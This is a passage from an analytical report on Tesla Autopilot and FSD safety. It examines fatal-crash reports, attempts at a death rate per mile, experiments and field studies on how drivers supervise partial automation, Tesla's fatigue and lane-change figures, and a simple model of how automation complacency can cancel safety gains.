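In 2026 Lambert and Electrek matched Tesla's redacted reports to several fatal crashes that the press had covered as ordinary accidents. Two involved Teslas that had stopped on freeways. According to Popa, a truck hit a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida on 6 October 2025 and pushed it into another truck. On 31 October, a pickup hit another stopped Model 3 from behind on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died, and Tesla reported its driver assistance as "verified engaged" in both crashes.

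That status does not show why the cars stopped. The system may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would make it a cause of the crash. The driver may have become ill or fallen asleep, and the system may have stopped the car because nobody responded to its warnings. In that case automation might have prevented one crash but exposed the car to another. Or the driver may have taken over within the 30-second reporting window and stopped for an unrelated reason.

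NHTSA had previously investigated complaints that cars using partial automation braked suddenly with nothing ahead. It closed that investigation because of a "low demonstrated hazard", but said that closing it did not mean there was no defect. A car that stops completely in a freeway lane at night is in far more danger than one that briefly slows down, so the earlier finding doesn't settle the Florida and Arizona cases.

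In other cases, the explanation depends on which software was running. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which a Model 3 with driver assistance engaged killed an 82-year-old. If the car was on FSD, the system failed to obey the stop sign and the driver failed to correct it. If it was on basic Autopilot, which isn't designed to handle junctions, the driver was probably relying on the system to do something it couldn't.

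On 25 March 2026, a Tesla Model Y in Batavia, Illinois, turned left into the path of a pickup, and a passenger in the Tesla died. In *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, Lambert (2026) infers that FSD was in use because Autopilot cannot make such a turn. The inference is reasonable, but the headline is too strong, since Tesla redacted the software version and the driver could have taken over before turning. Lambert notes that FSD may not have been at fault. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further matches in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

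NHTSA's Autopilot investigation roughly indicates how much the term "engaged" overstates the system's role in crashes. Of the 29 fatal crashes in which someone had alleged Autopilot use, NHTSA found that driver misuse apparently played a role in at least 13. It excluded most of the others because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on, or there was too little information. The proportion may differ in the recent reports, which rely on Tesla's confirmation that a system was in use.

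### Whether a death rate per mile is possible

A death rate would avoid comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes, and it would measure the outcome that matters most. FSD has covered enough miles to distinguish a large difference in death rates from chance. The main difficulty is finding out how many people have died in crashes involving FSD.

Tesla Deaths' *Every Tesla Accident Resulting in Death*, a volunteer database, counts 772 deaths worldwide in crashes involving Teslas up to October 2025. It links 65 of them to Tesla's automation, including two to FSD. Tesla had reported 6.4 billion FSD miles by November 2025. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, over 3.3 trillion vehicle miles. The table also uses the seven deaths in Tesla's federal reports for July 2026, and assumes monthly FSD mileage of either 600 million, as in the previous winter, or one billion.

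| Deaths | Miles | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 linked to FSD | 6.4 billion | 0.03 |
| 7 in July 2026 | 1 billion | 0.7 |
| 7 in July 2026 | 600 million | 1.2 |
| About 40,000 in the US in a year | 3.3 trillion | 1.2 |

These estimates imply that FSD is either about 40 times as safe as the US average or no safer. The lowest estimate is not credible, because it implies an advantage several times larger than even Tesla claims for major collisions. The database depends on news coverage, which often doesn't mention whether automation was on. For example, it lists a Tesla driver killed in Arizona on 31 October 2025, apparently in the Mesa crash, but doesn't link the death to Autopilot or FSD.

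The July estimates, by contrast, overstate the death rate because they divide deaths involving either Autopilot or FSD by FSD miles alone. They also count every death in a reported crash, whether or not the system contributed. One month is a small sample, with only four fatal crashes and a 95% confidence interval for that count of about one to ten.

Comparing deaths linked to automated driving with Tesla's other deaths provides little evidence of whether the systems improve safety. If Autopilot and FSD had accounted for 11% of all Tesla miles (roughly FSD's share of North American miles in the February 2026 figures) and had been as deadly as manual driving, the database should link about 85 deaths to them. It links 65, but that apparent advantage would disappear if journalists had missed just 20 more cases like the one in Mesa.

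The US average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles is also a poor benchmark. It includes motorcycles, old cars and more driving on dangerous rural roads, which makes Teslas look safer by comparison. But it counts each death once even when several vehicles are involved, so it understates the comparable risk. If a typical fatal crash involves 1.5 vehicles, the comparable figure for deaths in crashes involving any one vehicle would be 1.8. Teslas may also protect their occupants better than the average car, which would lower their death rate even if the automation prevented no crashes.

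NHTSA is better placed to calculate a death rate because it has the unredacted reports and can demand mileage data, but its count would probably still be incomplete. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's cars had never reported to the company, and NTSB concluded from the Ford cases that the federal database probably misses some crashes involving partial automation.

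## How well drivers supervise

Researchers study how people supervise in general, not only before crashes, by staging hazards on test tracks and in simulators, or by lending volunteers cars fitted with cameras. Drivers can fail by looking away from the road, by watching a hazard without realising that the car won't deal with it, or by responding correctly but too late. These failures need different remedies, because a reminder to watch the road does little for someone already watching it.

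### Looking away

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent a 2017 Volvo S90 to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each. The car had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires hands on the wheel. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) used video to measure how often the drivers handled a phone, ate, groomed themselves or did similar things on limited-access roads. In the second half of the month, they were more likely to do these things, or to take both hands off the wheel, with Pilot Assist than when driving manually.

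Volvo updated the car's software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The first two groups became more distracted over the month while using Pilot Assist. The last group was distracted from the start, for more than 30% of the time they had the system on, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

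The 30% figure comes from only nine people. They used different software from the other groups, and the researchers had also recruited them for their highway mileage and trained them with more emphasis on the system's benefits. The figure also measures activities, not eye movements. These nine held a phone for 9% of their driving time, manual and assisted combined, compared with 2% or less in the other groups, but people can hold a phone without looking at it. Drivers may also save such tasks for when the system is on, in which case their total distraction would rise by less than the comparison suggests.

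IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that in an earlier study of the same system, drivers were more than 12 times as likely after a month to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as without it. But drivers rarely do this. In the later study, no group had both hands off the wheel for more than 0.7% of its driving time.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people who were new to partial automation and drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles. At the time, the car monitored attention only by sensing whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it showed a message, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out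 of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| Week | Initial reminders only, per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

Over the month, initial reminders became 26% more frequent (95% confidence interval 15% to 38%) and escalated warnings became 64% less frequent (23% to 83%). Drivers apparently learned how long they could do something else before they had to nudge the wheel. They sometimes nudged it with a knee.

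They also took their hands off the wheel more. They had at least one hand on it at the start of 80% of reminders in the first week, but only 43% in the fourth. Part of that drop could come from drivers learning to hold the wheel in a way that avoids reminders. However, multiplying the hands-off shares by the reminder rates gives roughly 50 hands-off reminders per 1,000 miles in the first week and 190 in the fourth, an increase too large for that explanation alone. Drivers also spent more time looking away from the road around the reminders. The researchers coded video only from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it, so these changes may not apply to Autopilot driving as a whole.

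Reminders in the study also measured attention poorly. About half of the initial reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough. Of the 16 lockouts, 12 involved the same driver. Nine lockouts had usable video, and in eight of those the driver's hands were on the wheel when the reminder sequence began. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes one Tesla driver who forgot to nudge the wheel during a phone call, and another who kept switching Autopilot off by accident while trying to prove that their hands were on the wheel. Tesla has since added a cabin camera to its monitoring.

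Drivers also seem to look away from the road for longer when using partial automation. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) summarises research by Morando and colleagues on highway driving around the moments when Autopilot disengaged. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot than in manual driving, especially those directed downwards or at the central screen. The average glance lasted 0.3 seconds longer, and the proportion lasting over two seconds rose by 425%. Long glances could still be uncommon with Autopilot, since the same increase from 1% of glances, for example, would bring them to about 5%.

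One experiment, however, found that drivers' mental workload was higher with Level 2 automation than without it. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, measured workload by timing drivers' responses to a simple signal while they drove. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), which published the study, suggests that drivers may therefore pay more attention to their surroundings under partial automation. The extra workload could also come from keeping track of what the system is doing, which the test can't separate from watching for hazards. Drivers may also try harder in an experiment than on their own commute.

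### Looking without expecting a failure

Drivers can crash even when they are watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 people supervised a seemingly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The vehicle ahead then suddenly left the lane, revealing a stationary object that the automated car did not respond to. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%, 95% confidence interval 19% to 39%) hit the object while looking at it.

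These drivers knew that the system had limits. The researchers had told them to supervise continuously and given examples of when they would have to intervene, including for objects in the lane. Reminders during the drive kept their eyes on the road.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used video of the same 76 people to work out when each reacted. The object, a garbage bag or an inflatable car, came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the leading vehicle, and reappeared about three seconds before the car would reach it. Afterwards, the researchers asked the drivers how far they had trusted the automation to handle the situation.

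| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise, median | 7.6 seconds before the object | 7.3 seconds before |
| Start of steering, median | 1.1 seconds before | 1.9 seconds before |
| Drivers who crashed | 21 | 0 |

The four drivers with intermediate trust also avoided the object. The two groups in the table noticed something unusual at about the same time, but those who trusted the car waited longer to steer. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none braked. Nearly all of them (95%) said afterwards they had expected the automation to act. The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the timings, because drivers gave them after the event, and someone who had just hit an object might cite trust as the reason.

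Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not measurably reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 people with that requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it, and the two groups began steering at about the same time. Pipkorn and colleagues caution that holding the wheel might still help in other emergencies, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

Inattention earlier in the drive may have contributed to the crashes. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a related analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. They were looking at the right place in the final seconds, but may not have been following the traffic closely enough to realize they had to act.

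The 28% collision rate can't be applied to public roads. The track had no other traffic, the objects were soft, and a safety driver sat in the back, all of which could have made people slower to intervene. All 76 drivers were supervising, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have hit the object while driving manually. Some probably would have, with only three seconds to respond, though manual drivers would have had no reason to wait for the car to steer.

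### Acting too late

Drivers can also respond too slowly even when they understand that they need to act. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested 48 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each drove through a town at 30 mph, sometimes manually and sometimes with a hands-free system that steered and held the car's speed. The researchers told them the system could not detect hazards, so they had no reason to expect it to brake.

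Drivers looked at pedestrians who stepped into the road, and at cars that turned across their path, about equally early in both modes, but they braked or steered later when supervising. The table gives the average time at which they braked or steered, relative to when the hazard developed.

| Hazard | Manual driving | Hands-free automation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 seconds before | 0.39 seconds after | 0.97 seconds |
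| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 seconds after | 0.66 seconds after | 0.64 seconds |
| Oncoming car turning | 1.64 seconds before | 0.59 seconds before | 1.05 seconds |

At 30 mph, a car travels 9 to 14 metres during these delays. For the pedestrian from the left, who stepped out two seconds ahead of the car, the delay took up about half of that time. Manual drivers were also more likely to brake or steer as a precaution when a pedestrian approached the road but then stopped at the edge, while supervising drivers tended to wait until a hazard developed.

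Parts of the experimental design may exaggerate the delay. Participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason not to intervene early. The researchers also counted any steering movement of more than two degrees as a response, and manual drivers make some of those movements in ordinary steering. But a potential hazard appeared about once a minute, so these drivers were probably more alert than someone who hasn't had to intervene for weeks. The result applies most directly to hazards that a system misses, because a real system would often brake for a pedestrian by itself.

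*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recordings came from cars with openpilot, driver assistance software that owners can add to an existing vehicle, though the carmaker's own system was driving in two-thirds of the clips. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers for planned manoeuvres, such as turns and lane changes, and studied 6,206 that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle.

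In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, so people often step in on their own initiative. This is weak evidence of how early they step in, because pressing the brake usually switches the system off, and the median gap between the two was only 0.08 seconds.

Time to collision is a better measure of how much margin the driver had. It is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second has two seconds. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after disengagement was below the lowest in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2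 seconds after disengagement.

The margin would often keep shrinking for a moment after a manual driver braked too, because a car takes time to slow down. Most takeovers were not close calls. Among takeovers in which the car was approaching a vehicle ahead, the median of the lowest time to collision after disengagement was 8.7 seconds. But of the 749 safety-critical takeovers reviewed, 323 were classified as rapid approaches to a vehicle ahead, and in 40% of these the time to collision fell below two seconds.

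These recordings can't establish how well people supervise overall. They include only cases where the driver took over, not those where the driver should have but didn't. They also lack eye-tracking data, so a late response could mean the driver was looking away, trusted the system to brake, or had just been cut off by another car. People who install openpilot and share their recordings may also know more about the technology's limits than most owners.

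### Tesla's figures on attention, fatigue and mirror checks

None of the field studies of distraction above covers FSD, but Tesla's submission to European regulators does. It contains figures on attention warnings, fatigue and the checks that drivers make before lane changes, and Tesla interprets them as evidence that drivers remain attentive.

Between 6 October and 5 December 2025, Teslas using FSD in North America made 513 million automatic lane changes. The car had warned the driver to pay attention in the seven seconds before 2.16% of lane changes on highways and 2.81% of those on other roads. Tesla concludes that drivers are rarely distracted during them.

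The short window makes the percentages look smaller. If those seven seconds are typical of FSD driving, drivers receive a warning about every five minutes on highways and every four minutes on other roads. About a quarter of the lane changes that followed a warning came after a request to look at the road, and the rest came after only a request to put hands on the wheel. Requests to look at the road would therefore come about every 20 minutes. Tesla's percentages are low, but they amount to 13 million lane changes in two months that began shortly after a warning. Tesla wants permission in Europe for FSD to begin manoeuvres in the same circumstances.

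Monitoring systems can also miss inattention entirely. They have to allow some glances away from the road, and Ford's classified the driver in the San Antonio crash as attentive while he was mostly looking at a screen. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, Alexandra Mueller, who led the institute's tests of these safeguards, said that many vehicles "don't adequately monitor whether the driver is looking at the road". Even a perfect camera would have detected no inattention in most of the test-track drivers in the seconds before they crashed, so a driver who gets no warning may still not be ready to intervene.

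Tesla's fatigue data provide a direct comparison with manual driving.

| Highway driving, North America, 2025 | Fatigue events | Miles | Events per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD | 701 | 1.58 million | 0.44 |
| Manual, with crash avoidance features | 2,744 | 2.05 million | 1.34 |

The rate ratio is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.36. Tesla attributes the difference to FSD making driving less demanding. This is plausible, since holding a car in its lane for hours is tiring. But Tesla doesn't explain how it chose these miles, which are a tiny sample of the highway miles in its collision data. The interval is also probably too narrow, because one very tired driver can cause many events.

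Tesla did not adjust for time of day, which strongly affects tiredness. Still, only an extreme difference in when FSD and manual miles were driven could explain the whole gap. Suppose fatigue events were ten times as frequent late at night, and 5% of FSD miles fell in those hours. If FSD had no effect, about 37% of manual miles would also have to fall in those hours to produce the same ratio. Differences in trip length could also bias the comparison in either direction.

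The way Tesla detects fatigue may be a bigger problem. Tesla says its drowsiness warning uses the cabin camera and responds to "fatigued driving patterns". If these patterns include drifting within the lane, a tired driver will show fewer of them with FSD on, because FSD is steering. The comparison would then partly measure how well FSD drives. Tesla could fix this by recalculating the rates using only signs that don't depend on steering, such as how long drivers' eyes stay closed.

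For the third set of figures, Tesla used cabin cameras in its European test cars to record where drivers looked in the five seconds before a lane change. The figures cover 12,294 manual lane changes and 16,013 made with FSD.

| Drivers who made at least one check | Manual | FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Before moving left | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| Before moving right | 81.4% | 91.8% |

Tesla calls this "strong evidence against overreliance", but the drivers were engineering staff whose job was to supervise the system. Their behaviour shows that a trained person can keep checking with FSD on, but it doesn't show that an owner will do so after months of uneventful commuting. Tesla says demonstration drives with people who were not trained safety drivers gave consistent results, but its public summary doesn't include the figures. A short demonstration also can't reveal habits that take weeks to develop, as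 they did in the IIHS and MIT studies.

Tesla also counted a glance at the car's screen as a check, along with glances at mirrors and side windows. The screen shows surrounding traffic, so looking at it can be part of supervising. It also shows maps and music, and a driver who relies on it sees only the vehicles the car has detected. Separate figures for mirrors and windows would better indicate whether drivers are checking the system's decision for themselves.

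### From attention to crash rates

The field studies are much too small to measure crashes. At the Autopilot crash rate Tesla reported for the third quarter of 2021, the 14 drivers in the Model 3 study would have had about 0.002 crashes between them. Such studies can show that drivers' behaviour changes, but the effect on safety has to be inferred.

Researchers can't apply the known risk of long glances in manual driving to Autopilot, because a lapse doesn't carry the same risk in both modes. In manual driving, someone who looks down for three seconds isn't watching the lane or the car ahead. Partial automation usually handles both, so the same glance may be less dangerous most of the time but more dangerous when the system misses something. IIHS calls the safety effect of the behaviour in the Model 3 study "hard to measure", partly because those drivers' lapses were shorter but more frequent.

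The experiments show what drivers do after a system misses a hazard, but researchers chose when that happened. The number of crashes this causes on public roads also depends on how often systems miss hazards and how much time drivers then have to respond.

Tesla could study the link between attention and crashes more directly than anyone else, because it records both warnings and collisions across its fleet. It could compare FSD collision rates, on the same classes of road, between drivers who are often warned to look at the road and drivers who rarely are. Similar rates would suggest that the lapses the camera detects matter little. A much higher rate among the often-warned drivers would suggest that the benefit of FSD depends heavily on who is supervising it, although those drivers may also crash more when they drive manually.

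## When lapses of supervision cancel the gain

A carmaker that halves the number of situations its system mishandles will halve the resulting crashes only if drivers stay as watchful as before. If they become much less watchful, crashes could increase.

### A model of supervised driving

A simple model needs four quantities. All except *m* are counts per million miles.

- *a*: situations that end in a crash unless the driver acts
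- *m*: the share of those situations in which the driver does nothing or acts too late
- *c*: crashes that neither the driver nor the system can prevent
- *b*: crashes that people have when driving the same roads manually

The crash rate under supervision is then:

supervised rate = *a* × *m* + *c*

This equals the manual rate when drivers miss a certain share of the situations:

break-even miss rate = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *a*

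If drivers miss more than that, they would crash less often with the system off.

Tesla's figure for manual driving on North American highways gives *b* = 0.213 major collisions per million miles. Tesla publishes neither *a* nor *c*, so *a* = 10 (one situation every 100,000 miles) and *c* = 0.05 are assumptions.

(0.213 − 0.05) ÷ 10 = 0.0163, or 1.6%

Under these assumptions, a driver who misses more than about one situation in 61 loses the whole benefit of the system. The value of *c* is plausible, because another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind in more than 35% of Autopilot crashes, and the same share of FSD's highway rate of 0.118 would be about 0.04. The value of *a* is a guess, and it affects the result far more. The break-even miss rate is 16% with *a* = 1 and 0.16% with *a* = 100.

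The closest published model, in Koopman and Osyk's *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), covers test cars with a trained safety driver. It also multiplies the rate of system failures by the rate at which the supervisor fails to correct them. Koopman and Osyk add that people's ability to supervise changes as failures become rarer, so a maturing system can be harder to supervise safely. They suggest that a similar analysis could apply to highly capable cars sold to the public, whose drivers have no such training.

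### How a better system can crash more

Suppose drivers miss 0.7% of the situations in the example above. Engineers then improve the system until it needs the driver only twice per million miles, but drivers come to trust it and miss 5% of those situations.

before: 10 × 0.007 + 0.05 = 0.12

after: 2 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15

The improved system makes only a fifth as many dangerous errors but crashes about 25% more often. Both versions are still safer than manual driving because the break-even miss rate has risen to 8.2%.

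In general, an improvement backfires if *m* grows by a larger factor than *a* shrinks. In the example, *a* fell fivefold and *m* rose about sevenfold. This condition does not depend on *b* or *c*. It compares two versions of a system with each other, not with manual driving.

The next table continues the example by assuming that *m* keeps rising by a factor of about 2.3 each time *a* halves, until drivers miss everything.

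| Situations needing the driver, per million miles | Share missed | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.19 |
| 0.17 | 100% | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.06 |

The crash rate peaks slightly above the manual rate of 0.213, when the system is so reliable that nobody supervises it. After that, every improvement reduces crashes, because supervision can't get any worse. Once *a* falls below 0.163, the car is safer than manual driving even with nobody watching. In this example, the dangerous systems are therefore those good enough to be trusted but not good enough to drive alone. However, the pace at which *m* rises is invented. If *m* levelled off at 5%, for example, every further improvement would reduce crashes.

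### Why drivers may miss more as systems improve

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) analysed the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. They also monitor equipment poorly once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

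Some industrial plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, drivers who are required to nudge the steering wheel can do so without paying attention to the road.

A driver who takes over also needs to know what has been happening. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a driver may have only a few seconds. Bainbridge thought the response to failures that develop that fast had to be automatic. She also thought nobody should build a process if a reliable automatic response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

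The half-hour limit may not apply directly to driving, because the road changes constantly and drivers have reasons to watch it besides checking the automation. But dangerous system errors are rare enough for the argument about long trouble-free operation to apply. Someone who drives 10,000 highway miles a year with the system on would encounter one every ten years if *a* is 10, and every 50 years if *a* is 2.

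Drivers also see many harmless errors, such as a badly chosen lane, which remind them that the system is fallible. If a software update removed the harmless errors but left the dangerous ones, *m* could rise without any fall in *a*. Koopman and Osyk allow for this by requiring that both the number and the kinds of failure be compatible with human supervision.

Later researchers called the loss of vigilance "automation complacency". According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey treats complacency as a matter of attention, in which people look less at whatever a machine is handling. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) lists three contributing factors: the impression that the system has become more reliable, a lighter workload and the belief that the system can cope with difficult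 situations. A better system is likely to strengthen all three. Marketing can strengthen the last without any technical improvement, and Koopman warns in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that carmakers have an incentive to blur the line between supervised and driverless systems.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes a person and a machine that both monitor for the same events. In that model, people rely more on the machine when it is better at detection, and less capable people rely on it more. As the machine improves, the person contributes less to the outcome. Drivers who behave this way may use their attention sensibly on most trips and still miss the rare event that the machine can't detect.

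### The evidence from other kinds of work

Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to test whether more automation makes people worse at handling its failures. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, such as a system that only diagnosed a fault and one that also chose the response. The researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and measured how closely that ranking correlated with people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1.

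| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine performance but worsened performance after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall farther. The contrast was sharper in six experiments that compared systems that only supplied or analysed information with systems that also chose what to do. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure, although the second figure appears to come from only two of the six. Partial automation belongs in the second group because it decides how to steer and brake.

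These correlations show the direction of the effect but not its size, so they can't supply a value for *m*. Most participants were students. The experiments also varied how much the automation did, whereas *m* in the worked example rises because the automation fails less often. Failure in the meta-analysis meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand. A driver faces a harder problem when the system misses a stationary car but keeps running normally, because it gives no warning that it has failed.

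Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the effect occurs outside the laboratory. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find it. In a separate exchange with another researcher, they doubted that anyone can predict performance in a complex system from such experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator study had not properly tested the prediction.

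The dispute matters less for cars, because nuclear operators are trained experts and most car owners have no training in supervision. Drivers also behaved as the theory predicts in several supervision experiments, including the track tests in which those who trusted the car steered later. But none of this shows that *m* grows faster than *a* shrinks, which must happen for an improvement to backfire.

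Better design might also keep *m* down. In slides that NASA hosts, Wickens argues that people handle failures better if they can see what the automation is doing. A car could show which vehicles it has detected, for example, though the driver would have to look away from the road to check.

### When driver and system catch each other's errors

The argument for supervised automation is that a crash requires two failures instead of one. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a paper on AI systems in general, gives an example. If a person catches 80% of hazards and a machine catches 60%, and their errors are unrelated, only 8% of hazards (0.2 × 0.4) get past both. The person alone would miss 20%, so the machine helps even though it catches fewer hazards than the person does.

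The machine adds no benefit if it fails on every hazard that the person misses, because the combined miss rate stays at 20%. The benefit also disappears if the person relaxes and catches only 50% of hazards. The machine misses 40% of the other half, so the combined miss rate is again 20% (0.5 × 0.4).

The same reasoning applies to the driving model. If highway driving presents 100 hazards per million miles and manual drivers miss 0.163% of them, the result is the 0.163 avoidable crashes in the worked example. A system that handles 90% of the hazards leaves ten for the driver. If the driver stays as alert as before, the crash rate falls from 0.213 to about 0.07. The whole benefit would be lost only if the driver became ten times as likely to miss a hazard, which is the same break-even rate of 1.6% as before. This large margin explains how a system could reduce crashes even though its drivers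 are more distracted.

The margin is smaller if the hazards that the system fails to handle also tend to be hard for people, as may be the case with glare and fog. It shrinks further if the system creates new hazards. For example, a car that starts to drive through a red light adds to *a* without having handled any hazard for the driver.

According to *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, a person and a machine work best together when the machine checks the person's work as it happens rather than replacing them. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) does this, whereas partial automation leaves the checking to the person. This difference may help explain why studies find a large benefit from AEB but not from partial automation, although drivers also use partial automation for far fewer miles.

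Partial automation could also make drivers better supervisors by tiring them less. If the low fatigue rate that Tesla reports for FSD is real, it would lower *m*, especially late in a long trip. But *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* lists passive fatigue, which comes from having too little to do, among the main causes of poor supervision. Which effect is larger may depend on the length of the trip.

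### What has been measured

Tesla has published the manual rate *b* and the total supervised rate of 0.118. If *c* is 0.05, then *a* × *m* is 0.068, but very different systems could have the same product.

| Situations needing the driver, per million miles | Share missed | Crash rate with supervision | Crash rate if nobody supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07% | 0.12 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.12 | 10 |
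| 1 | 6.8% | 0.12 | 1.05 |
| 0.24 | 28% | 0.12 | 0.29 |

The system in the first row depends on almost perfect supervision, while the system in the last row would be only somewhat worse than a manual driver even without supervision. The two can't be distinguished by their crash rates. Tesla attributes its low collision rates to the combination of driver, monitoring and software, and writes that FSD's safety doesn't depend on the system performing flawlessly.

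The manual rate, *b*, also has to match the conditions in which people use FSD. If those conditions are easier than the ones behind the 0.213 figure, *b* should be lower. At 0.15, for example, the break-even miss rate would fall from 1.6% to 1.0%.

Tesla probably has much of the data needed to estimate *a*. Its European submission cites "disengagement rate improvements" and refers readers to its fourth study, but the public version of that study contains only fatigue figures. A raw disengagement rate would not be enough, since drivers also take over for comfort or to change route. Tesla would have to work out, perhaps by simulation, which takeovers prevented a crash. It could then calculate *m* directly:

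*m* = crashes the driver could have prevented ÷ (those crashes + takeovers that prevented a crash)

Tesla's tests on fixed routes in European cities produced no safety-critical events in about 14,000 miles. That distance is too short to settle the question, because the true rate could still be as high as 210 events per million miles.

Outside Tesla, researchers have measured *m* only in staged failures. The 28% in the table is the collision rate from the track experiments. Other experimental designs may overstate how well people respond to failures. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the researchers warned participants that the system might fail, and the simulated car headed for a motorcycle in every automated trial. Such experiments can show how people respond when they expect trouble, but not when they face the first serious error in years.

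The change in FSD's collision rate over time gives indirect evidence. Tesla reports that drivers disengaged the system less often in 2025 than in 2024. This could mean that the system needed less help or that drivers missed more. If only the second were true, collisions would have risen, but off the highway, major collisions per mile fell by 40% to 43% on each class of road. Unless drivers became choosier about when to use FSD, *a* must have shrunk faster than *m* grew, which is the opposite of what happens in the worked example. On highways, the change was between a 21% fall and a 75% rise, so the data fit either outcome.

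### What the model leaves out

The model treats *m* as a single number, but it varies between drivers. Suppose one driver in ten misses 10% of dangerous situations and everyone else misses 0.5%. If they all drive equally far with the system on, the average miss rate is 1.45%, just below the break-even rate of 1.6%. If each inattentive driver uses the system for twice as many miles as each of the others, the average rises to 2.2% and the benefit is gone. Crashes therefore depend on who uses the system most as well as on how well the typical owner supervises it.

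Drivers can also cause a crash by intervening, as in the accidental Autosteer overrides that NHTSA found. The model has no term for such crashes, and counting only the situations that drivers miss would make the system look safer than it is.

The rate of airbag deployment also doesn't distinguish between crashes by severity. A driver who never notices an obstacle doesn't brake, so the car may hit it at full speed, as both Fords did in the fatal BlueCruise crashes. More people could therefore die under automation even if airbags deployed at the same rate with and without it.

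Driving skill may also decline. Bainbridge observed that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, as later generations would not. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) adds that people who can no longer take over competently come to depend even more on the automation. In cars, this would raise *m* and also cause crashes when the system is off. A use study would count those crashes under manual driving, making the automation look better by comparison.

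If drivers used the improved system in the worked example for half of their highway miles, loss of skill would have to raise their manual crash rate by about 30% to cancel the gain. None of the studies of supervision has followed drivers long enough to detect such a change.

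## Why the sources disagree

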